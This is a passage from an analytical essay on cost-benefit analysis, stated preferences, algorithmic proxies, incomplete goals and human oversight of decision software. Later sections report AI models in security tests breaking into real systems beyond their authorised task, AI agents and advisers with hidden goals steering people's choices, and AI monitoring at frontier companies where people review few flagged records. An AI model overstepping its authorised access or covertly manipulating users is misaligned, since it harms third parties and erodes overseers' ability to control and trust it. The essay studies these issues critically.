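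Russell Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, accepts many of Sagoff's arguments but doubts that people have separate roles as citizens and consumers. Keat sees a conflict between two values that people share as a culture, protecting nature and pursuing consumption. On this view, a student's wish to ski isn't automatically less worthy than her wish to protect the valley, and calling one of them a citizen's judgement doesn't settle which should take priority.

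Resources' *Environmental Economics Not Dead but Thriving* defends economists against Sagoff partly by pointing out that their methods have become popular. It cites a 1990 US law that let power stations trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Popularity doesn't answer Sagoff's objection, but the permits suggest a compromise. Congress decided how much pollution to allow, and prices determined only which power stations would cut their emissions.

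The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that people properly value different things in different ways, for instance by using a tool but respecting a person. Anderson (1993), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality*, argues that human life and the environment aren't mere commodities, and that treating them as such ignores their proper role in public life. One objection is that a city with a limited budget must trade safety against other things. If it refuses to build the road barrier, it has implicitly valued each death avoided at less than $6 million. Anderson's point still has some force, because a council can reach that decision by discussing its duties to residents, without ever treating the $6 million as its reason.

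Sen objects to treating a public choice like a purchase. How much someone will pay for toothpaste doesn't usually depend on what her neighbour pays, but how much she will give to protect nature may well depend on what others give. Suppose she says she would pay $20 to undo the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Taken literally, this means that her $20 alone would repair everything, which nobody could believe. If the $20 is instead her share of a joint effort, she has to guess what others will do. If they contribute, she might give more, or she might give less because her money would hardly matter.

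Sen would instead ask people to choose between complete options that include what everyone else would do and pay. For the road barrier, people might choose between everyone paying $3 more in tax to build it and nobody paying anything, which is more like voting in a referendum than naming a price.

### Values with no exchange rate

Pricing also assumes that some amount of money could make up for any loss. Holland's *The Assumptions of Cost-Benefit Analysis* discusses a survey in which people said they would pay an average of $89 to help maintain the population of African elephants. Someone willing to pay $89 might still deny that $90 would compensate her for losing the elephants.

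*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year in the secure country should make her prefer it. If it doesn't, the options are neither equal nor ranked. Philosophers call such options incomparable, but a survey that requires a number will still produce one.

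Some decision theorists think that a rational person has to close such gaps. Suppose she swaps the first option for the second, since she doesn't prefer either, and later swaps back to a version of the first with $100 less. Each swap seemed acceptable, but she has lost $100. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap. Critics answer that if she always plans this carefully, she will behave like someone whose preferences have no gaps. Even then, a planner would have no reason to treat one of the possible rankings as hers.

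Adding up what people would pay can also favour violating rights. Suppose 1,000 residents would each pay $50 to stop a newspaper from criticising their mayor, and its editor and readers can offer only $10,000 to let it continue. The total favours censorship by $40,000. Issues in Science and Technology's *Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking* points out that economists can consider only the options that respect basic rights, then pick the one with the largest net benefit. Sen would allow a broader cost-benefit analysis to count a violation of rights as a bad consequence in itself. Either way, someone has to decide which rights matter and how much, and they can't settle that by measuring willingness to pay.

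### Sunstein's defence and its limits

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defends cost-benefit analysis mainly as a way to correct errors in judgment. People overreact to vivid dangers and overlook the side effects of preventing them. After a fatal crash, a council might spend its whole safety budget on the bend where it happened, even though another bend kills more people. A table of costs and benefits would make that mistake easier to see. Sunstein also thinks cost-benefit analysis helps officials resist lobbying.

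In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), Sunstein treats people's welfare as the real goal and money as an imperfect measure of it. He accepts that the distribution of gains matters, and he recommends break-even analysis for benefits that are hard to price, such as dignity. Suppose a wheelchair ramp costs $50,000 a year more than its measurable benefits, and people use it 100,000 times a year. Officials can ask whether entering a building without help is worth at least 50 cents each time, which is much easier than deciding exactly what it's worth.

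His answer to the wealth objection depends on who pays. Suppose low-income tenants would each pay at most $40 for a safety improvement that adds $60 to their rent. If the city used the average value for all residents, $80, it would require the improvement and leave each tenant $20 worse off by her own valuation. The tenants' lower figure is the right one to use here, even though it is low partly because they are poor. But if somebody else bears the cost, the tenants would gain from the improvement, and using their own figure would rule it out.

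Sunstein's argument is a good defence of showing officials the figures, but a weaker defence of a preference-only system, because he relies on officials to notice when dignity or distribution should change the answer.

### Equal tokens and quadratic votes

A city can rely on stated preferences without letting the rich outbid everyone else. It could give each resident one vote, which treats them equally but ignores how strongly they feel. Or it could give each resident an equal budget of tokens to spread over several proposals, like the play money that Wharton's students spend on courses. But if each token counts as one vote, people have a reason to put all their tokens on a single proposal, even if they care almost as much about another.

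Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, discourages this by making each extra vote on the same proposal more expensive:

cost in tokens = (number of votes)²

One vote on a proposal costs 1 token, three cost 9 and ten cost 100. A resident with 100 tokens can buy ten votes on one proposal or five on each of four. The cost of the next vote on a proposal rises roughly in proportion to the number she already has on it, so someone who cares twice as much about a proposal has reason to buy about twice as many votes.

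Suppose ten people live beside a dangerous bend, and in a quadratic vote each spends 49 tokens on seven votes for a barrier. Sixty others slightly prefer a new park, and each spends 1 token on one vote against the barrier. The barrier wins by 70 votes to 60, but would lose an ordinary vote by 60 to 10. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting, with 100 tokens each, to rank bills competing for limited funds.

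Early versions of quadratic voting used real money. Someone who spent 100 times as much as her neighbour would get ten times as many votes, so wealth would still matter, though less than in an auction. Giving everyone the same number of tokens removes that advantage but creates other problems. One person needs 100 tokens for ten votes, but two people can get five votes each for a total of 50, so the system rewards fake accounts and secret deals. Tokens also show how much someone cares about a proposal only compared with the others on the ballot. A resident whose life is at risk on every road gets the same 100 tokens as one who rarely goes out. Tokens, like rankings, also can't show whether a project is worth its cost.

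### Are preferences too thin a guide for AI?

AI developers face a similar choice about what to ask people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In the raters' comparisons, correcting dangerous medical advice and correcting a spelling mistake may each count as one preference.

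Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using only ordinal comparisons can always find the model that a developer would like best. They collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much raters would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another, and models trained on these did better on standard tests. To put raters on a common scale, they divided each rater's figures by how much those figures varied. A rich rater therefore gains no influence by naming larger sums, but a rater who cares more about everything also loses influence. This scaling suits their purpose, which is to serve a single developer's preferences, not to settle disagreements among the public.

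Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better measurement would not solve a deeper problem, which is that preferences are "thin". A recorded preference shows that someone puts one option above another but not why. Suppose two residents both want the barrier, one to protect children who walk to school and the other so that he can take the bend faster. If the city proposes a speed camera instead, they will disagree, and their recorded preferences would not have predicted this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to model how people judge options by several distinct values, which people then try, and sometimes fail, to weigh against each other.

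Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think developers misdescribe what raters do. A rater who judges whether an answer is helpful or harmless is applying a standard, not saying what she would enjoy. They propose making such standards the goal. The people affected would negotiate the standards, which would differ by role, such as an assistant or a self-driving car. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, but a fair rule could give copyright holders a veto. Preferences would still be evidence of what people value. The proposal would also allow simple scoring in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

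Preferences are an even weaker guide if an AI can change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people could succeed by shaping what they want. Sen had raised a related problem about projects that move people from villages to cities, since the move may change the values by which people judge it. But the paper also notes that economists and others already have formal models of changing preferences, so developers may be able to improve the preference approach instead of abandoning it.

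A defender of preferences could also say that they include moral judgements. A resident who thinks censorship is wrong prefers a city without it, so a system that recorded all her preferences would record her principles too. This broader definition makes the approach more flexible, but Sagoff's complaint still applies, because the system would weigh her principle against her neighbour's convenience as if both were tastes.

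The harder question for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is who gets to set the standards. They expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome, which seems plausible for rules such as traffic laws. Where people can't agree, or can't negotiate every detail, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using rules that people would hypothetically agree to. A person or AI system would then have to predict the result of a negotiation that never took place, and residents would find that prediction harder to check than their own survey answer of $80.

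## Can choosing goals be separated from predicting and deciding?

Choosing goals can be only partly separated from predicting and deciding. The separation works when a forecast concerns exactly what people care about and someone has asked them how bad each kind of mistake would be. But designers often have an algorithm predict something easier to measure, and no stated goal covers every situation. Algorithms can also change the preferences they are supposed to serve. In a trial with professional analysts, participants chose, 86% of the time, the option that a coin toss had assigned to their AI agent.

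### How sure the system has to be

Suppose software predicts each evening the probability p that ice will form on the dangerous bend, and the city can close the road overnight. A false alarm occurs if the city closes the road and no ice forms, so drivers take a needless detour. A miss occurs if the road stays open and ice forms, so cars may crash. Let F be the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of a miss.

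- Expected harm of closing the road: (1 − p) × F
- Expected harm of leaving it open: p × M

Closing the road is better when its expected harm is lower:

(1 − p) × F < p × M

F < p × (F + M)

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The last line gives the decision threshold. If a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, F is 1 and M is 4, so the city should close the road when the chance of ice is above 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Given the same forecast of a 15% chance of ice, a city with the 20% threshold leaves the road open and a city with the 10% threshold closes it.

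Any threshold also implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is compared with the other. A threshold of 50%, the default in a lot of software, treats them as equally bad. Using the ratio from the Dane County bail trial, someone might think needless cash bail is 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. If they also think cash bail would prevent the arrest, they should impose it only when the chance of an arrest is above 64% (1.78 ÷ 2.78).

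The philosopher Richard Rudner used similar reasoning in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

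Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single level of confidence would suit them all. A preference-only system divides the work the same way. The model estimates a 15% chance of ice, and the residents' views about detours and crashes determine the threshold.

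Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 15% has accepted the hypothesis that 15% is the right figure. Jeffrey denied this, since someone can be 15% confident of something without accepting a further claim about that confidence. Jeffrey seems to be right about an ideal reasoner, but in practice a forecast depends on many earlier choices, such as which old crash reports to trust and when to stop testing the model. In 2000, the philosopher Heather Douglas gave an example from dioxin research, in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. Counting a borderline case as a tumour makes the chemical look more dangerous. A pathologist could report a probability for each slide instead, but few people would do this for every small choice in a long study.

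A threshold also treats each case separately, while some goals concern a whole population. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) discusses employment services that predict a job seeker's chance of finding work and recommend help such as a training course. A simple threshold might be enough if the government only wants as many people as possible in work, but it might not be if the government also wants to encourage particular groups to gain qualifications. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore score each algorithm on its main objective plus a weighted sum of statistics about society, such as the change in women's unemployment. A formula that scores outcomes in this way, and that the algorithm tries to maximise, is called an objective function. Someone has to choose its weights, which most people would find harder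 than comparing a detour with a crash.

In these services, a caseworker reviews each recommendation. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that if caseworkers can change any decision, the government no longer controls which goals the system achieves. In an experiment on a standard dataset, even a limited number of changes had a large effect. This supports the case for preference-only systems, because a person who reviews decisions may replace the public's goals with her own.

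### An accurate forecast of the wrong thing

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as more time with a nurse, to patients with complex health needs. To find these patients, some used a commercial algorithm that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested the algorithm on the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital. The algorithm didn't use race, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients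 to get the same score.

The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up about 18% of the group above the cut-off. The researchers calculated that this share would have been about 47% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify.

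Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new algorithms on the same patients to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm was trained to predict total cost, and 27% when it was trained to predict the number of active chronic illnesses.

The algorithm's manufacturer found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators asked the manufacturer's parent company, UnitedHealth, to investigate. In 2021, Obermeyer and others published a guide that advised organisations to compare what each algorithm predicts with what it ideally should predict.

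Asking the public for a goal wouldn't have prevented the mistake. People would probably have said that the programme should help the patients who need it most, but hospitals don't record need. Whoever chose cost as the proxy decided who would get help, although the choice looked like a technical detail. The number of chronic illnesses is a better proxy but still imperfect, because doctors haven't diagnosed every illness and the sickest patients may not benefit most from a nurse's time.

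Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. His team could measure the error using the hospital's records, and the manufacturer could reduce it by changing what the algorithm predicted. Doctors who overlooked the same patients would have been much harder to study or correct. But finding the error required people who understood both the goal and the data, while the public in a strict preference-only system understands only the goal.

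### Goals and rules both leave gaps

Written rules have a similar problem even without machine learning. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness, describes software that a state used to decide whether ill people qualified for a caregiver. One question was whether the person had foot problems. An assessor answered no for one person because that person was an amputee. A human reviewer would have noticed at once that this answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the software had no place for that information. The chapter also warns that programmers who turn a vague policy into code may settle the unclear points themselves and so make policy.

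In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield explain why better drafting can't fully solve this. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what each side must do in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and some things that matter are too hard to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give AI systems are incomplete for the same reasons.

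They give the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its way, the robot has no reason to avoid it, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same contract would walk around the vase, because she knows that her employer would object if she broke it and that law and custom add terms the contract leaves out. A road-safety algorithm could make a similar mistake if the residents' survey covered only deaths and money: it could recommend cutting down every tree near a road. The city could add trees to the survey, but it would then discover the next omission through another bad recommendation.

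Capable AI models know a lot about law and custom, so they could fill many of these gaps as the human worker does, but they don't always do so. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in its security tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error gave it access, and it broke into real systems. None of the instructions said which systems were part of the exercise.

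One model identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional company. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This fits the comparison with contracts well, because the model filled a gap in the task in the way that let it continue.

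Another model's behaviour is harder to explain by a gap. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real, and clearer evidence made little difference until it was unmistakable. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness, which here means a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the task. It considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything and the usual safeguards are on. In one re-creation, this model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did similar things about 30% of the time.

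Developers could respond by ranking rules above goals. Microsoft AI proposes this in its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the code puts human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a sort of constitution for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that Microsoft means the code to guide model development from 2027, so it is too early to know how well models will follow it.

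A rule can cover situations that nobody foresaw. A ban on blocking the only route to a hospital, for example, applies to every project the city's software considers. But people also have to decide how likely an action must be to break a rule before the system has to avoid it. Suppose that stopping a security test needlessly does 1 unit of harm and attacking a real company does 99. By the threshold formula, the model should stop once the chance that the company is real exceeds 1%. A model that assigns a 90% probability to being in a simulation should therefore stop, but a rule that only forbids attacking companies the model classifies as real would let it continue. A rule against any action with the slightest chance of causing harm would stop a system from doing almost anything. So rules reduce the damage that an incomplete goal can do, but they require people to supply limits and tolerances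 as well as preferences.

### When the algorithm shapes the preference

The residents' $80 is useful only if it comes from the residents, but software that helps them answer can influence the figure.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, measured this influence in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 people who specialise in estimating cause and effect to analyse data with an AI agent. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. Along the way, they faced four choices between options that an expert could defend:

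| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported a different option. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss.

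The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). In their later explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

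The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation itself. A fifth coin toss determined whether it favoured extending or ending the service, which changed the analysts' recommendations by 17 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. But the four earlier coin tosses predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues hadn't planned this last analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. It suggests that an agent can influence a decision without arguing for it, by influencing what people measure. Choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar partly determines what counts as success, as the choice between cost and illness did for the hospital.

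The trial supports only cautious conclusions. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and the agent usually gave its view before they gave theirs, so many may have had no preference for it to change. Both options were reasonable, so agreeing with the agent wasn't a mistake and saved time. Working with AI also had large benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those with it.

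The agent also had instructions to take a side, which an ordinary agent wouldn't have. But KIberblick reports that an agent without those instructions still picked the same combination of five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts used that agent, its usual choices could look like a consensus among experts. Turner (2026) warns in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound even though it depends on judgement calls that its author barely considered.

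Software can also lead people to choose things that are plainly worse for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people rate their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. Some people got a neutral adviser, and others got one with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. The hidden goal shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Most people whose adviser had a hidden goal still called it helpful.

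People's satisfaction afterwards is therefore a poor test of whether a system served their original preferences. A shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) used a stricter test, letting people choose between keeping the book they had picked and taking a $1 bonus. People whom a chatbot had tried to persuade to pick a sponsored book valued their choice at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion. This could mean the persuasion did them no harm, or that it changed what they wanted as well as what they chose.

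Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. A city could also use the trial's method to check its survey, by randomly assigning a small sample of residents to get help answering from software that favours either more or less spending on safety. If the two groups gave similar answers, the city could be fairly confident that the answers came from the residents. If one group said $100 and the other $50, the average would largely reflect how the city had set up the software.

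### A principal who can't check the agent

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. Dowding and Taylor (2024) apply this idea to algorithms in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*. Their standard example is a car owner who hires a mechanic because she lacks the skill or time to repair the car, so she can't easily tell whether he has done unnecessary repairs. If she checked everything he did, she might as well have done the work herself. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that the principal "can never hope completely to check the agent's performance".

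An algorithm has no financial interest of its own, but it can still pursue something other than what its user wants. Dowding and Taylor imagine someone who likes exciting action films and a recommendation algorithm that has learned to look for pictures of flames and smoke. Most action films fit both descriptions, so the user is happy with the recommendations. With a wider choice of films, the recommendations may stop matching the user's taste, because the algorithm doesn't select films for the reason the user likes them. The car owner could ask her mechanic for his reasons, but even the people who built a large AI model can't follow every step of its computation.

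The company behind an algorithm adds a further conflict of interest. Dowding and Taylor call algorithms that serve both a user and a company "double agents", such as a shop's software that steers customers towards products with higher markups. When such software makes a bad choice, the customer can't tell whether it was because of the company's interest or an error that the company would also like to fix.

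They still think delegation can be worthwhile. A person who wants to watch more classic films could set an algorithm to favour them, and so follow her considered preference instead of her habits. They also point out that people often rely on things they can't check. Airline passengers don't inspect the engines, because they trust safety standards and the people who enforce them. Ratings, certificates, independent audits and competition between providers could give people similar reasons to trust algorithms.

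This solution works better for choosing films than for making decisions about roads, because a resident can't switch to another city's software. Dowding and Taylor deliberately limit their analysis to people who have some say in whether to use an algorithm. The resident would depend on auditors, who can only help if they question the algorithm's goal as well as its forecast. For example, an auditor who checked only how well the hospital's algorithm predicted costs would have approved it.

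Leading AI companies are already trying a similar division of labour on a large scale. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that people still set the overall direction of research and make the most important decisions, while AI agents do most of the work and other AI systems monitor it. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if agents also start to choose research priorities, people may lose track of which goals the agents are pursuing. The companies have shown that a few people can direct a great deal of work this way, but they have much weaker evidence that the work serves those people's goals, because people review so little of it.

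People can safely leave some of the work to algorithms, such as forecasting ice on a road and comparing the forecast with a threshold, but they can't set a goal once and leave the rest. Choosing a proxy or deciding when to revise it takes both a view about what matters and knowledge of how the system works. Even if the traffic engineer never vetoed a barrier, the city would therefore still need someone like her to check whether the formula measures what the residents meant, and to have it changed when it doesn't.

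## What is lost when no person makes the decision?

Even if an algorithm made fewer mistakes than any judge or official, people might have good reason to object to letting it decide alone. They might be unable to understand the result, challenge it, or hold anyone responsible for it. A fair procedure and an institution that accepts responsibility would meet most of these objections, even if software made the first decision. Adding a person to approve each result often doesn't help, and that person may take the blame for a system she can't control.

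### Reasons and appeals

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected an appeal by Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. Before sentencing him, the trial judge had read a report that included his high scores from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that estimates how likely someone is to commit another crime. The company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret and warned against using the scores for sentencing. Loomis appealed partly because he couldn't check the scores. The court reasoned that most of the data came from his criminal record or his own answers, and that the judge had given the scores little or no weight. But it required written warnings with future scores and barred judges from using them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

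Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, point out that the algorithm may not have left Loomis worse off. He plausibly got the same sentence he would have got without it, and as a white man he didn't suffer from its apparent bias against Black defendants. They think the court system still wronged him, because respecting someone includes letting him understand how others judge him. Loomis needed that understanding to decide whether to appeal and on what grounds. They think he had a claim to it even if it couldn't have helped him, much as a kind lie can wrong someone even if the truth wouldn't have changed what they did.

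The COMPAS questionnaire also asks about things the defendant isn't responsible for, such as how old he was when his parents separated and whether a parent or sibling ever went to jail. Using the answers may make the predictions more accurate, so a more accurate algorithm could be more objectionable. Rubel and colleagues don't rule out such facts completely, but they argue that the more a system relies on them, the harder it is for a defendant to accept it as fair.

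They apply similar reasoning to Washington, D.C., which dismissed teachers with low scores on a rating system called IMPACT, roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. A large part of the score was an estimate of how much each teacher had raised her pupils' test scores. The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that such rankings are unstable and that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores.

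That is mostly a complaint about accuracy, but Rubel and colleagues argue that better measurement wouldn't be enough. Suppose the ratings measured learning perfectly, and two teachers scored badly, one because she set unsuitable work and the other because her classroom had no air conditioning. Teachers couldn't reasonably accept a rule that dismissed both. A defender of the ratings could call this another bad proxy, which seems right, since the schools wanted to judge teaching and measured learning instead. But the teacher in the hot classroom still needs some way to point out the problem.

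She could do so without a human making the first decision. Software could issue the rating, show her the data and the main reasons, and give her time to appeal to a person before the rating took effect. Houston's school district, which rated teachers with a similar secret system, offered nothing like this and refused to correct mistakes in a teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change everyone else's. A federal court agreed that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. A human committee that refused to correct its errors would have been just as unfair. A published formula can be easier to challenge than a person's decision. The Dane County bail formula uses only a handful of facts, so a defendant can see which one to dispute, whereas a judge may not know what swayed her.

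Appeals have limits. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that people have to ask for a review after the decision has harmed them, and that many don't know how or lack the means. Delaying the decision's effect would help with the first problem, and free advice would help with the second. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points to a limit that is harder to remove. People can usually respond to a decision only after someone has fixed the target. A teacher can dispute her pupils' scores, but not whether test scores should decide who keeps a job. In a preference-only system the public could decide that, but teachers are a small part of the public.

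### Attention to the individual

An appeal lets someone correct the record, but the record may leave out what matters. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that databases tend to record what people did but not why. They imagine a law school whose algorithm looks for applicants who will pass the bar exam and get a lucrative job. The algorithm could predict both perfectly and still overlook someone who wants to do low-paid work in the public interest.

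They also think a good admissions office is slightly inconsistent on purpose. It mostly applies the same standard, but makes exceptions for unusual applicants and tries to put together a varied class. Consistency can also spread a mistake. An applicant treated unfairly by one bank's loan officer can try another bank, but if every bank uses the same software, they may all turn her down.

Two teachers in Tennessee had good reason to complain that nobody was judging them as individuals. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art, subjects without standardised tests, so the state rated them partly on the average results of their whole schools. In 2013–14 the schools' scores fell from the best possible to the worst. Their own classroom assessments remained excellent, but Wagner lost her bonus and Braeuner couldn't be considered for tenure. A more accurate school average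 wouldn't have helped them. A federal court rejected their claims because the policy needed only a conceivable rational connection to a legitimate aim.

People don't always pay much attention to individuals either, as the brief bail hearings in the mid-Atlantic city showed. A judge who thinks a defendant looks dangerous is also generalising from people she has seen before.

Software can now also consider information that doesn't fit in a table. A language model can read an applicant's letter, discuss her reasons and suggest an exception, although Solove and Matsumi wrote in 2024 that machines couldn't yet make value judgements. The model may still lack empathy, and someone who asks for mercy may want to put her case to a person who can imagine being in prison. That is a good reason to hold a human hearing before a prison sentence, but not to require one before the city builds a road barrier,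 because the city isn't judging anybody. Solove and Matsumi also mostly limit their argument to decisions about people.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose the city's road software learns from new data and stops recommending barriers on bends beside cycle paths, and a cyclist dies on one of those bends. The programmers never wrote a rule to leave out the barriers, the residents only stated what they were willing to pay, and no engineer looked at the bend. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it. When a machine keeps learning after its release, perhaps nobody meets those conditions.

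But the city chose to use software it couldn't predict, and it can answer for that choice, much as the owner of a dangerous dog answers for a bite. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for the way institutions can hide their responsibility for such choices. They imagine a business owner who wants to replace her older staff with cheaper contractors. She hires a consultant who she knows will recommend it, then presents the layoffs as his conclusion. They accuse Houston's school district of something similar, because it dismissed teachers while stressing how rigorous its software was.

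A real gap might remain if the city had tested its software thoroughly and the cyclist died from an error nobody could have foreseen. But a careful engineer can also make an unforeseeable error, and the city could compensate the family in either case.

Institutions often have a person approve each decision so that someone is responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they may take the blame for a failure and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

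After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and all three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. The chief had previously said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to use or sell the technology. The officers could still have investigated properly, so they deserve some of the blame.

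*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites sixteen known crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact and returned control to the driver. Nobody can assess a road and steer around an obstacle in that time, but the drivers were formally in control when their cars crashed.

### When adding a person doesn't help

Crootof and colleagues call the reasoning behind many of these arrangements the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software handles routine work well and that people cope better with surprises, so they add a person and expect both strengths. But the combination creates new problems, such as suddenly handing control of a car to a driver who wasn't paying attention.

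Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms. The evidence he reviews suggests that people often can't, even apart from the inaccurate overrides by bail judges. People tend to accept a computer's advice even when other information contradicts it, and to miss problems when the computer gives no warning. In London, police judged live facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. Explanations can make people trust bad advice more, and training reduces the problem without removing it. The warnings that the Wisconsin court required may not help much either. In an experiment that Solove and Matsumi describe, they had no significant effect on people's decisions.

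There are exceptions. Green cites a child-welfare service in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But finding the errors probably gets harder as software improves. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

Green also finds a contradiction in the Loomis ruling. The court approved of COMPAS because its scores could improve sentencing, which they can do only by changing some sentences. Yet the court upheld Loomis's sentence because the scores had made no difference to it.

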